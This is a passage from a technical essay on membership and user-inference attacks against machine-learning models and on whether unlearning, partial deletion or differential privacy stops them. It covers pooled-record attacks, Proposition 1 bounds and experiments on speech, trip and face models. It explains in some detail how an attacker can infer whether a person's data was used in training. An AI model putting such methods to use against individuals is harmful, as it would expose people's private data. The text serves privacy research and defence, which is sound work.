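So an attacker with a twentieth of the records has seen about 99.8% of the recording. To test how well an attacker could do with a short excerpt, the experiment would have to give them consecutive windows. It would need a separate recording to test user inference.

### Why weak signals add up

Pooling works for the same reason that a large opinion poll is more accurate than a small one. Suppose that training on a record raises its score by d standard deviations on average, and that the scores otherwise vary at random along a bell curve. If the attacker averages m independent scores, the random variation shrinks by a factor of √m while the average difference stays the same. The AUROC is then

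AUROC = Φ(d × √m / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If d is 0.2, one record gives an AUROC of about 56%, which is almost useless. Averaging 25 records gives 76%, 100 records give 92% and 400 records give more than 99%.

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured this in OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. They repeated one stage of its training, on 50 billion tokens, with some of the original text replaced by new documents. The new documents came from 7,814 pairs, nearly all matched by source, length and difficulty, and one document from each pair was chosen at random for training. The original model was an almost ideal reference because it had trained on the same data in the same order, apart from the replacements.

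For documents that the new model had seen once, the AUROC was 76.7%. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members, the attack found only 3.8% of members. Averaging over ten documents raised the AUROC to 94.9%, and averaging over twenty raised it to 99.0%. With 13 matched pairs, a statistical test had an 80% chance of detecting that the collection had been in training. The gain from pooling is similar to the one in the EEG experiment, although these collections contained unrelated documents rather than one person's work.

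The number of pairs an attacker needs depends heavily on the reference model. If the attacker retrains the model on the same data in another order, 14 pairs are enough. With only the published version from before this stage of training, the attacker needs 87. Attacks with no reference model had an AUROC of 56.6% at best. Someone attacking a fine-tuned open model may find a reference model more easily, because the original is often public. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that needs only the token probabilities from the original and fine-tuned models and no extra training.

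Other recent papers report much better results for record-level attacks. *Pop Quiz Attack* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) turned training examples into multiple-choice questions and reached an average AUROC of 87.3% across six models, including GPT-4o. Its models, data and methods are too different from those in the OLMo 2 experiment for a direct comparison. The advantage of the OLMo 2 experiment is its coin toss, which makes it unlikely that the attack was picking up some other difference between the members and non-members.

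Pooling records has a limit, because averaging reduces only the variation that is independent across records. In Kandpal and colleagues' news data, AUROC rose from 62.0% with one article to 68.1% with 50, whereas independent scores would have raised it to about 98%. This is probably because articles from one site share subjects and style, so fine-tuning may make all of them easier or harder to predict, even if the site was not in the training data.

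Banaei and colleagues measured a shared shift of this kind. Training on one scientific paper raised the paper's average log-probability by 0.023 per token compared with its matched partner. Papers the model had never trained on also gained 0.042, because it had trained on many other papers. When they compared 13 unseen papers with unseen posts from a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials.

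This spillover is a source of error for someone testing a particular paper, but user inference relies entirely on it. Training on some of a person's emails makes that person's other emails easier to predict. The attacker still has to rule out spillover from other people, because a model trained on messages from everyone in an office except one may also get better at predicting the missing person's messages.

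### How much membership gives away

Some researchers think the danger is exaggerated. Domingo-Ferrer imagines an attacker, Alice, who wants to know whether a model trained on data about her neighbour Neil. She knows his age, job and postcode, and finds that a matching record was in the training data. Unless the data covers the whole population, the record could belong to someone else with the same details, so Neil can plausibly deny that it is his. If the data covers everyone, Alice already knew that Neil was in it.

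*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) calls this the membership paradox. Even with data on the whole population, Alice can be certain of Neil's income only if everyone who matches his details has a similar income. She might therefore run a successful attack and still learn nothing definite about Neil.

Jebreel and colleagues also ask whether the attacks would work in practice. They require that the model is not badly overfitted and is accurate enough to use, and that the attack is reliable and computationally feasible. They reviewed 61 combinations of attack and dataset and judged only 16 reliable. No attack met all the conditions.

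Their test of reliability takes account of how rare members are. If a share p of the candidates were in the training data, the probability that an accusation is correct is

precision = (p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

TPR is the share of members that the attack identifies, and FPR is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. Jebreel and colleagues set p, the share of candidates who are members, at 10% and require a precision of at least 95%. LiRA's record-level result on EEG, with a TPR of 7.41% and an FPR of 0.1%, gives a precision of 89%, just below the threshold. The user inference attack on the Enron emails has a precision of 38% at an FPR of 5%, so most of the users it flags would be non-members.

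Tests on medical models also give the critics some support. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* found no statistically significant difference between the scores of members and non-members. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek and Yun, 2025) found limited but measurable leakage from a model that answers questions about patient records.

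But the argument from deniability depends on other people sharing the details the attacker knows. That is plausible for an age, a job and a postcode, but much less so for an hour of someone's EEG or 50 of their emails, which can single out a person even when the training data doesn't cover the whole population. Neil could still claim that the attack had made a mistake, but he could not plausibly claim that the recording belonged to another man of his age.

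The critique also counts a disclosure as serious only if it is close to certain. But an employer or insurer may act on much weaker evidence, and a wrong accusation can also hurt someone. Jebreel and colleagues accept that uncertain results may give leads for further investigation. They and Domingo-Ferrer accept that membership is sensitive when everyone in the training data shares a condition such as HIV. Medical datasets often consist of people with one diagnosis.

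The attacks on classifiers in the review mostly test one record at a time, and the evidence for a threat is weakest for these attacks. The pooled attack on EEG may well pass the reliability test, but it required 64 extra models and complete data on every candidate. The attack on the Enron emails needs no extra training but makes too many mistakes. Neither shows that an ordinary attacker could reliably expose a particular person today, but they do show that an attacker with many of someone's records, or with new samples from that person, can use information that a test of single records would largely miss.

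### Which deletion stops which attacker

A deletion stops an attack if the attacker can do no better against the resulting model than against a retrained one. The table assumes that the deletion is exact and that the developer has found everything in the forget set.

| What the attacker has | What the attacker wants to find out | Deletion that stops the attack | Why a smaller deletion may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
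| One record | Whether the model trained on it | The record, its copies and any windows that overlap it | Copies and overlapping windows contain the same data |
| Many of one user's training records | Whether the user was in the training data | Every record assigned to the user | The attacker can pool the records that remain |
| Fresh samples from a person | Whether the model trained on anything from that person | Every record from the person, under all their accounts | The remaining records still teach the model the person's habits |
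| No training record, only access to the model | A specific text, such as a password | Every record containing the text, whoever supplied it | One remaining copy may be enough to reproduce it |
| A name and a few facts | Whether the training data contained information about the person | Every record about the person, whoever wrote it | Other people's records still describe the person |

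## What remains when only part of a person's data is removed

If a developer deletes half of someone's emails and retrains from scratch, those emails no longer affect the model. But an attacker who knows the person may still be able to tell that the model trained on their data, because:

1. One person's records resemble each other more than they resemble other people's.
2. A model that trains on them learns some of what they have in common.
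3. The records that stay in the training data are enough to teach it much the same thing.

How widely this argument applies depends mostly on how much data counts as "enough". Someone who deletes 10 of 100 emails is in a very different position from someone who deletes 97.

### What one person's records have in common

Kandpal and colleagues build the resemblance into their mathematics by modeling the training data as a mixture. Each text comes from picking a user at random, with heavy contributors more likely to be picked, and then drawing from that user's own distribution. Real people fit this model to varying degrees, which partly explains why the user inference attack did much better on the Enron emails than on Reddit comments. The attack's AUROC was 57% on scientific abstracts, where the "user" was each paper's first author, who may not have written the abstract. Crediting abstracts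 to the wrong person makes people look more alike than they are, so 57% probably understates how distinctive these authors are.

Research on private training also offers a hint that each person's data is distinctive. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examined an algorithm that works well if different users' records change a model's parameters in nearly the same direction. On Enron emails, and on book summaries grouped by book, the average changes were about ten times too far apart for the algorithm to help. Some of that spread is probably chance, since most users had only a few records.

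Models easily pick up features shared across a user's documents. Kandpal and colleagues inserted a repeated string into some users' documents and called these users "canaries". On the news articles, five repeated tokens were enough to raise the attack's AUROC from 63% to 69%. Gradient clipping, a common safeguard that limits the size of each change to the parameters, made no difference to the attack because the canaries' documents changed the parameters no more than other users' documents did.

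Stopping training early did not help much either. The attack reached 95% of its final AUROC after 5% of fine-tuning on news articles and 18% on Reddit comments, when the model typically still had a lot to learn about everything else.

### How the signal shrinks as records go

Kandpal and colleagues also worked out how strong the signal should be in an idealised case. Let T be the attack's score and a the person's share of the training data, and suppose the attacker has an unlimited supply of new texts by that person. Proposition 1 in their paper puts T between two limits:

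log(a) + KL < T ≤ a × χ²

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) and the chi-squared divergence (χ²) both measure how far the person's writing is from everyone else's. For any text x, let r(x) be its probability under the person's distribution divided by its probability under everyone else's. KL is the average of log r(x) over the person's texts, and χ² is the average of r(x) over the same texts, minus 1.

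The proof assumes that both models are perfect. The fine-tuned model gives each text exactly the probability that it has in the full mixture of users, and the reference model gives it exactly the probability that it has in the mixture without this person. The ratio of the two probabilities is then

(1 − a) + a × r(x)

and T is the average of its logarithm. Dropping the (1 − a) makes the ratio smaller, and the average logarithm of what is left is log(a) + KL, the lower limit. The upper limit uses the fact that log(1 + t) is never more than t. If the person has no data in the training set, the two models are identical and T is zero.

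Suppose an employee wrote 100 of the 10,000 emails in a training set, and KL is 8 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). For a 100-token email, this means each token is on average only about 8% more probable in her emails than in her colleagues'. Her share is 1%, so T is at least log(0.01) + 8, or about 3.4. If the company deletes a random half of her emails and retrains, her share falls to 50 in 9,950, and T is still at least 2.7.

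| Her emails left in training | Her share of the data | Lower limit for T | T if all her emails are equally distinctive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.03% | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.01% | −1.2 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

The lower limit depends on the logarithm of her share, so it falls by only about 0.7 each time the share halves. It stops guaranteeing a signal when about three emails remain. With perfect models, however, T itself stays above zero until her last email is removed. The last column shows this for the simplest case, where r(x) is e^8 (about 2,981) for every email she writes.

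The proposition assumes a perfect model, and this assumption matters most when few records remain. It requires the model to work out a person's whole writing style from three emails among 9,900, which no real model could do. Fine-tuning also changes the probabilities of texts by people outside the training data, so an attacker could easily mistake a T of 0.3 for noise. The proposition therefore probably exaggerates how much an attacker could learn from a few leftover records.

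In experiments by Kandpal and colleagues, the signal faded when each canary contributed fewer documents to fine-tuning, which amounts to deleting the others and retraining. On news articles, the AUROC was 77% when each canary had 100 documents and close to 50% when each had five. The results on Reddit comments were similar. Exactly deleting 95 of each canary's 100 documents therefore hid these users from this attack, although a better attack might still find them.

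Partial deletion can therefore work if it removes nearly all of a person's data, but a small deletion achieves very little. Deleting a random tenth of someone's records, as in the clinic patient example, would lower the limit in Proposition 1 by only about 0.1.

Which records are removed also matters. In the news collection, 11% of the articles were exact copies of others from the same site, many of them due to errors in collecting the pages. One site's notice about choosing a care home appeared some 3,000 times. Removing the copies eliminated about two-fifths of the attack's advantage over guessing, even though the remaining originals contained all the same text. The attack's AUROC fell from 65.7% to 59.1%, and the share of sites it identified at a false-alarm rate of 1% fell from 4.3% to 1.8%. The attack also worked on the Enron and Reddit collections, which had no copies, so duplication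 does not fully explain its success.

Proposition 1 suggests why choosing records carefully could do more than deleting them at random. Random deletion reduces a person's share of the data but leaves their remaining records as distinctive as before. Deleting every email with an unusual signature would reduce both their share of the data and the KL divergence. A person's share also falls when a developer adds other people's data. When Kandpal and colleagues enlarged the Reddit collection from 2,774 users to 5,194, the AUROC fell from 60% to 56%.

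### Attackers who hold the old records or the old model

An attacker who has the person's training records can pool them instead of relying on new texts. In the earlier example of independent scores, where each record shifts the score by 0.2 standard deviations, pooling 100 records gave an AUROC of 92%. Suppose the developer deletes a random 50 of them. The AUROC is still 84% if the attacker knows which ones are gone and ignores them, and 76% if the attacker doesn't know and pools all 100.

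Deleting some records may make the remaining ones easier to identify. Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, ran a standard membership inference attack on an image classifier before and after some of its training images were deleted by retraining. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the attack recognised 82% of the retained images as members before the deletion and more than 90% afterwards. These percentages do not count false alarms, so part of the increase could come from the attack labelling more images as members whether or not they were in the training data. Earlier research found a related "privacy onion" effect, in which removing the most exposed records left a new layer of records exposed.

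Anyone who saved the old model's outputs can learn more by comparing them with the new model's. Fu and colleagues trained a classifier to sort images into deleted, retained and never used. On CIFAR-100, with retraining as the deletion method, it sorted 80% of images correctly, compared with a third for guessing. If someone withdraws a few embarrassing photographs and leaves the rest, an attacker who has copies of all of them might be able to work out which ones were withdrawn.

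### Near copies of the deleted records

*Forgetting Similar Samples* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the training data contains near copies of a deleted record. The near copies were altered versions of the original images and, for a set of questions and answers, 50 paraphrases of each original.

One test of the image models used an attack that reconstructs training images from a trained model. When an image had no near copies, the attack's reconstructions stopped resembling it after retraining without it, as expected. When near copies stayed in the training data, the reconstructions still looked very much like the deleted image, even after retraining from scratch.

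The language models, which had up to 3 billion parameters, took too much compute to retrain, so Xu and colleagues used eight approximate unlearning methods. Almost all removed an answer less thoroughly when paraphrases of it remained.

Xu and colleagues conclude that even retraining can fail to meet the definition of unlearning, because information about the deleted record survives. But the retrained model fully meets the usual standard, since it learned that information from near copies that nobody asked to delete. The problem is the choice of forget set, which left out those copies.

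One proposed remedy for images is to expand the forget set with the remaining images most similar to those already in it. This could work well for overlapping windows from one recording, but similarity is a poor way to tell whose data something is. The method could add a stranger's photograph and leave out most of the requester's own.

The experiment is strong evidence that near copies can undo a deletion, but weaker evidence about people's data in general, because two emails by the same person on different subjects are much less alike than two paraphrases. It is very relevant to the clinic's patient, because each of her windows shares half its readings with the next. If the clinic deletes a random tenth of her windows, almost every deleted window still has a close neighbour in the training data.

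Near copies can also cause trouble when only the attacker has them. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, deleted half the images in one class from several image classifiers, mostly by approximate methods. They then made changes to the deleted images that were too small for a person to notice, and compared how often each unlearned model and a retrained model still gave the right label. They define residual knowledge as the ratio

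Pr[the unlearned model labels an altered image correctly] / Pr[the retrained model labels it correctly]

A ratio above 1 suggests that the unlearned model has retained information about the image. On CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes, more than 7% of the deleted images showed residual knowledge. Some disagreement is due to chance, since two retrained models would also differ on a few altered images. But after exact deletion, neither model would have an advantage on average.

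The same experiments measured how quickly a model relearns the deleted images. The retrained model took about 17 rounds of fine-tuning. After unlearning with NegGrad+, which raises the error on the forget set, the model took one round, even though its accuracy figures had looked close to the retrained model's. User inference relies on new samples that resemble the training records, so a developer who tests a deletion only on the exact records in the forget set could miss what an attacker using user inference would find.

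### When deleting a fifth seems to delete everything

A result in *PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the whole argument. The researchers trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on Enron emails and news articles, then asked it for private details such as people's email addresses. It answered correctly 14.5% of the time. They then applied negative preference optimisation, an approximate unlearning method that trains a model to avoid particular outputs, to a fifth of the private records. Correct answers fell to about 0.5% both for that fifth and for the four-fifths they had left alone.

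But the details were still in the model. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned it briefly on 50 examples, it gave the right answer for 57% of the records they had tried to delete and 58% of the others. After the same fine-tuning, a model that had never trained on the emails was right 13% of the time.

The method had suppressed a type of answer without removing the data behind it. The suppression spread to records that pushed the model's parameters in similar directions, whether or not the people had ever emailed each other. This also made the model differ from a retrained one, which would still have learned from the four-fifths of the records that remained. A developer who tested the deletion only by asking the model questions would have wrongly concluded that unlearning a small forget set had removed everyone's data.

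### People who resemble many others

The argument for full deletion is weakest for people whose data closely resembles other people's. *FUNU* (Li, Ye and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a shop's recommendation system, where ten other customers have bought much the same things as Amy but nobody shops like Bob. Deleting Amy's data hardly changes the system, because it learns the same preferences from the other ten, whereas deleting Bob's may change it noticeably. The paper calls deletions like Amy's "unnecessary unlearning".

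Proposition 1 leads to the same conclusion. If a person's distribution is close to everyone else's, the KL and χ² divergences are both near zero, and so is T. User inference could barely detect Amy before the deletion, so deleting some or all of her data would give her little extra protection against that attack.

Li, Ye and Hu built a filter that saves time by skipping a deletion request when the remaining training data has enough similar images from the same class. The filter measures similarity using the trained model's internal features. On three image datasets, it skipped about 56% of randomly chosen requests.

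On two of the datasets, the resulting model was about as accurate as a retrained one on the images requested for deletion. On CIFAR-100, it labelled 55% of them correctly, compared with 44% for the retrained model. Some of the deletions deemed unnecessary would therefore have affected the model.

A filter like this can fail badly when the similar records belong to the person making the request. If the clinic's patient asked it to delete 360 of her windows, the filter would find many similar windows in the retain set, most of them hers, and might skip nearly all of the 360. If she asked the clinic to delete all her windows, her other windows would be in the forget set too, and the filter should skip far fewer. Li, Ye and Hu saw a shift in this direction when they requested deletion of half of one class instead of random images.

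Some formal guarantees have the same weakness. *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) describes a method that limits an attacker's chance of re-identifying a forgotten record to 1 in k, assuming there are no known dependencies between the deleted and retained data. That assumption is hard to maintain when the retained data includes the same person's other records.

Amy may still want her data deleted. Article 17 has no exception for people who resemble other customers, and one odd purchase could identify her even if the rest of her shopping is ordinary. If the ten similar customers later left too, her data would no longer be redundant, and the shop would have to delete the records it had skipped.

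### Protecting a record and protecting a person

Differential privacy sets the same kind of limit as approximate unlearning, but during training. A training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring datasets D and D′ and any set W of possible models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ W] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ W] + δ

A differential privacy guarantee depends on which datasets count as neighbours. Two datasets are neighbours in record-level differential privacy if one contains a single extra record, and in user-level differential privacy if one contains all the records of an extra user.

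The user-level version puts a direct limit on user inference. Let W be the set of models that lead the attacker to say "this person's data was used". The share of members that the attacker identifies can then be at most e^ε times the share of non-members wrongly flagged, plus δ. With ε = 1 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the attacker finds at most about 14% of members, however clever the attack. Removing one user's data produces a neighbouring dataset, so a developer whose ε is small enough could meet one person's deletion request by leaving the model as it is. (Requests from many people add up, and the guarantee weakens.)

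The rule for how a record-level guarantee weakens for someone with many records is called group privacy. If a procedure is (ε, δ)-private for one record, then for a person with k records the two numbers become

k × ε and δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

For 50 repetitions at ε = 0.1, this rule gives the earlier limit of e^5, or about 148, and makes δ about 1,400 times larger. For the patient's 3,599 windows at the same ε, one person's data could multiply the probability of a result by up to about 10^156, so the guarantee offers no protection.

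These are worst-case limits, and a real attack may be much less successful than they allow. Kandpal and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a model on the Enron emails with record-level privacy. The user inference attack had an AUROC of 88.1% without record-level privacy, 64.7% at ε = 2, and only 67.9% even at ε = 32. A typical sender had more than 200 emails in the training data, so at a record-level ε of 2, group privacy gives an ε of more than 400 for all of that sender's emails, which is too weak to guarantee the improvement they measured.

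Some of the protection may have come from the model learning less. Ordinary training had reached a lower error than the private model's at ε = 32 by a third of the way through its first pass over the data. The protection was also uneven. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the attack found 8 of the 68 senders in the training data, down from 19, but at a rate of 1% it found 6, up from 3. These counts are too small to show that privacy made anything worse, but they are no evidence that it protected the most exposed senders.

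Chua and colleagues compared two ways of giving each user the same guarantee. In the simpler one, which relies on group privacy, the developer keeps at most k records from each user, then trains with record-level privacy and enough noise to protect all k together. The cap discards much of the data from heavy contributors. In their version of the Enron collection, half the senders had at most two records, but one had 5,049, and a cap of ten would discard 5,039 of that sender's records.

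The other method, user-wise DP-SGD, builds the limit into each step of training:

1. Pick a random batch of users.
2. Take some records from each user and average the pushes that they would give to the parameters.
3. Shrink any user's average push that is larger than a fixed size.
4. Average the results over the batch, add random noise and update the model.

A sender with 5,049 emails can then change the model no more in any one step than a sender with a single email can. The procedure doesn't need to discard any records beforehand, because it can draw different ones each time it picks the user.

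User-wise training usually performed slightly better than group privacy. Chua and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. On the Enron emails at ε = 1, perplexity was 33.4 for user-wise training and 33.5 for group privacy. At ε = 8, the figures were 28.3 and 28.5. Without any privacy, perplexity was about 19, so protecting users at all made far more difference than the choice of method. An ε of 8 gives no useful limit on the success of an attack with a 5% false-alarm rate, since the limit multiplies that rate by e^8, which is nearly 3,000.

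The noise should do less damage with more users, because the same amount then has less effect on the average. Kandpal and colleagues say that studies of user-level privacy commonly use around 100,000 users, and that a collection the size of Enron's is far too small. They also note that existing methods assume each record belongs to one user, which is not true of email threads or shared documents.

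More recent work has not removed these difficulties. A 2025 study by Charles, Ganesh and colleagues used larger collections of news articles and posts from the programming site Stack Overflow. According to Chua and colleagues, it also found that user-wise training usually beats group privacy. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, lists users with many records and related texts among the reasons it is hard to calculate how much privacy a language model provides.

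Researchers still choose units smaller than the user. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) uses the prompt as its unit, so its guarantee weakens for someone who contributes 50 prompts, just as an email-level guarantee weakens for someone with 50 emails.

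## Experiments that delete whole people

Suppose the clinic deletes all 3,599 of the patient's windows, as she asked, but adjusts its existing model instead of retraining it. It then has to check whether the adjusted model retains anything it learned from her data. Testing the model on the deleted windows is only a partial check, because user inference works with recordings that a model has never seen. Several groups have deleted whole people from models of speech, travel, faces and video, and their findings depend a good deal on what they measured.

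### A speaker's trace in a speech-recognition model

*Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (Ok, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a speech-recognition model learns about its speakers, even though turning speech into text doesn't obviously require remembering who is talking.

The study uses recordings from the VCTK collection of 108 people reading English aloud. Ok and colleagues put 95 speakers in the retain set and five in the forget set, and kept the other eight as strangers, with a similar mix of genders and accents in each group. They also held back a tenth of the recordings by speakers in the retain and forget sets, so they had recordings by the forget-set speakers that no model had trained on.

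They then fine-tuned two copies of HuBERT, a model that had already learned general features of speech. One copy, the original model, was trained on all 100 speakers, and the other, the retrained model, on only the 95 in the retain set.

HuBERT processes a recording in a series of layers, each of which turns the previous layer's output into a new set of numbers. The attack in this study uses a simple classifier to predict from those numbers whether the recording comes from a member or a non-member. The attack requires access to the model's internals, which a customer of a speech service would not normally have.

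At the sixth layer, the attack's accuracy on the five speakers' held-back recordings was 0.75 with the original model and 0.52 with the retrained one. Neither model had trained on these recordings, so the difference most likely comes from the same speakers' other recordings, which only the original model had trained on. The original model had learned something about the speakers that carried over to sentences outside its training data.

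At the earliest layers, the attack had an accuracy above 0.8 with both models, although the retrained model had never trained on the five speakers. Voices differ, and the early layers preserve those differences whether or not the model was trained on the speaker. Someone who tested only the original model would have mistaken this accuracy for a privacy leak, which is why the retrained model is needed for comparison. In the last layers, which are the most specialised for words, the difference between the two models disappeared.

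These figures come from five speakers in one random split, so another five could give a noticeably different result.

Ok and colleagues also compared seven ways of removing the five speakers without retraining. All seven continued training the model on the remaining speakers' recordings. The table shows each model's results on recordings it had not trained on. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken. The membership score is a different measure from the layer-by-layer accuracies above, and it shows a smaller gap between the original and retrained models.

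| Method | What it does with the forget set | Word error rate, forgotten speakers | Word error rate, strangers | Membership score, forgotten speakers | Membership score, remaining speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Trains on it | 8.90% | 7.69% | 60.1 | 70.4 |
| Retrained model | Does not train on it | 11.05% | 7.06% | 52.7 | 69.8 |
| Further training | Leaves it out | 8.58% | 6.36% | 60.5 | 70.8 |
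| Gradient ascent | Raises the error on it | 99.61% | 6.57% | 64.4 | 78.0 |
| Random labels | Teaches wrong answers for it | 7.60% | 6.64% | 47.6 | 75.1 |
| Bad Teacher | Imitates an untrained model on it | 7.86% | 6.47% | 53.4 | 74.2 |
| SCRUB | Moves away from the original model on it | 99.56% | 6.33% | 43.0 | 77.6 |
| DUCK | Moves its features towards another group's | 8.90% | 6.96% | 58.9 | 74.9 |
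| SAID | Moves recordings away from their speaker's cluster | 9.55% | 7.30% | 52.6 | 74.8 |

SAID, the study's own method, attaches an extra classifier to the sixth layer and trains it to tell speakers apart, which makes each person's recordings form a cluster. It then finds the centres of the forget-set speakers' clusters and adjusts the model until their recordings are no longer near those centres. The resulting membership score is 52.6, almost identical to the retrained model's 52.7.

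In the last column, six of the seven methods made the remaining speakers, who had not asked for deletion, easier to detect, raising their score from 70.4 to between 74.2 and 78.0. Further training alone hardly changed the score, so the deletion itself seems to be responsible. Fu and colleagues saw a similar effect in image classifiers, where retained images became easier to recognise after a deletion.

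### Matching the retrained model or failing on the person

The retrained model makes errors on 11.05% of the forgotten speakers' words, compared with 8.90% for the original, so training on these five people prevented about two errors per hundred words of their speech. The retrained model still gets most of their words right because it learned English from the other 95 speakers. A successful deletion should raise the error rate to about 11%, and there is no reason to raise it further.

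One way to score a deletion is to ask how far it moves the model from the original towards the retrained one:

share of gap closed = (unlearned − original) / (retrained − original)

Ye (2026), in *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?*, calls this quantity closure. A score of 0 means the method changed nothing, 1 means it matched the retrained model, and anything above 1 means it overshot the retrained model. On the forgotten speakers' word error rate, SAID scores (9.55 − 8.90) / (11.05 − 8.90), or about 0.3, even though it closed the gap in membership score completely.

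Gradient ascent scores about 42. The model can no longer transcribe these five people at all, yet the attack detected them more easily than before (64.4, up from 60.1), probably because the model's strange behavior with their voices makes them stand out. A customer who had her recordings erased but kept using the service would also get gibberish.

The same mistake is easy to make in other tasks. In *Retain-Free Machine Unlearning for Speech Emotion Recognition*, Ren, Rammohan and colleagues (2025) removed between 10 and 100 recordings from a model that recognises seven emotions in Italian speech. They aimed to reduce its accuracy on those recordings to no more than chance, about 0.14. But a model trained without the recordings scored between 0.86 and 0.98 on them, because it could recognise anger or sadness from other examples. Reducing accuracy to 0.14 therefore produces a model unlike one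 trained without the recordings.

Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues (2025), in *Go Beyond Your Means*, consider people who don't want a speech-recognition system to be able to transcribe them. They took the smallest version of Whisper, a widely used speech-recognition model, and tried to make it fail on one speaker from LibriSpeech, a collection of 1,000 hours of English speech. They repeated this for five speakers and averaged the results.

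Their method, OrthoGrad, works out which change to the parameters would most increase the error on the chosen speaker. It then removes any part of that change that would also affect the error on a batch of recordings by other people. If g is the desired change and q₁ to qₖ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the other recordings' gradients, the method uses

g⊥ = g − Σ ⟨g, qᵢ⟩ qᵢ

where ⟨g, qᵢ⟩ measures how much of g points along qᵢ. The full method also includes some ordinary training on the other people's recordings. It raised the word error rate on the speaker's unseen recordings from 10.1% to 98.5%, while the error on the general test set rose only from 11.1% to 14.0%. SCRUB reached 100% on the speaker too, but also on everyone else.

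This experiment has no retrained speech model for comparison, though one is hardly necessary for its purpose. Before the procedure, Whisper's error was 11.12% on the recordings chosen for unlearning and 11.08% on the test set, so it had no visible advantage on these speakers that deletion could remove.

*Do Not Mimic My Voice* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studies text-to-speech systems that copy a voice from a sample supplied at the time of use. Such a system can imitate people who were never in its training data, so retraining it without someone's recordings wouldn't stop it from imitating them. A developer would have to train it not to.

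"Forget this person" can mean removing someone's influence, so that a model handles their data as it would a stranger's. It can also mean suppressing their identity, so that the model fails on that person or refuses to copy them, whether or not it ever trained on their data. Suppression requires some information about the person, because a model that fails on one voice and works for everyone else has to distinguish that voice from the others. Suppression may also be easy to detect. Anyone with a recording of the speaker could play it to the adjusted Whisper model, see the transcription fail, and infer that someone had asked for this voice to be blocked.

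A person may reasonably want to stop a model from imitating their voice or to have their data removed from it. A voice actor may care much more about imitation than about what happened in training. But someone who withdraws consent for the use of their data is asking for removal, and a high error rate on their voice is no evidence that their data has been removed.

### Trips, faces and videos

*TraceHiding* (Faraji and Papagelis, 2025) uses models meant to identify the user who made a given trip. The study covers 315 taxis in Rome, 57 people who recorded their outdoor movements by GPS, and 1,083 people who checked in at places in New York. It represents each trip as a sequence of hexagonal map cells. Faraji and Papagelis deleted 1%, 5%, 10% or 20% of the users, along with all of their trips, and ran every experiment five times.

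The method starts with two copies of the original model. One, the teacher, stays fixed, while the other, the student, is trained to match the teacher on the remaining trips and differ from it on the deleted ones. Distinctive deleted trips count for more: each has a weight of e^ξ − 1, where ξ is its distinctiveness on a scale from 0 to 1, so weights run from 0 to about 1.7. A drive along a busy motorway gets a low weight because many other people have made it too. This is sensible if the aim is to match a retrained model, which would still have learned the motorway from other drivers' trips.

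The table shows how often each model failed to identify the right user after the deletion of a random 10% of users. The TraceHiding column gives results for the version that scores distinctiveness by how predictable a trip's sequence of cells is. That version took about a fortieth as long as retraining.

| Data | Retrained model | TraceHiding | Further training only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome taxis | 87.7% | 89.8% | 76.5% |
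| GPS traces | 83.1% | 70.2% | 37.6% |
| New York check-ins | 80.1% | 68.6% | 12.2% |

TraceHiding comes much closer to the retrained models than further training does, but the retrained models still named deleted users correctly 12% to 20% of the time. A model never trained to name a particular user should almost never do so. The study's main text does not explain this result, which makes the comparison harder to trust.

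Faraji and Papagelis also tested a harder selection that favored users with more complex travel histories. The average membership score for the same version of TraceHiding improved from 35.7 to 31.5, while SCRUB's worsened from 34.0 to 36.5. The study describes this score as an AUROC in one place and as a distance from guessing in another, and the comparison includes no retrained models. The results suggest that the best method may depend on who asks for deletion, but they can't show how well either method protected the people with complex histories.

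Experiments on photographs show more clearly how much one person can matter. In *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) deleted between 5 and 50 people from models that predict a face's attributes or age group. The models do not predict who someone is, and identity is used only to choose which photographs to delete.

The method adds an external memory to the model, with one entry per person that averages the features of that person's photographs. To forget someone, the developer deletes their entry, then briefly trains the model on one new photograph of them and on other people's data. The table gives the mean average precision (mAP) on the deleted photographs, where 100 is perfect. The share of the gap closed is calculated from these figures.

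| Data and number of people deleted | Original | Retrained | Memory method | Share of gap closed | Attack's AUROC after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ, 20 | 70.2 | 65.1 | 69.3 | 18% | 56% |
| CelebA-HQ, 50 | 72.2 | 66.4 | 68.9 | 57% | 51% |
| CelebA, 5 | 69.3 | 50.1 | 50.5 | 98% | 40% |
| CelebA, 10 | 79.5 | 77.4 | 75.0 | 214% | 55% |
| MUFAC, 5 | 86.2 | 50.9 | 82.0 | 12% | 52% |
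| MUFAC, 10 | 95.6 | 54.3 | 80.4 | 37% | 53% |

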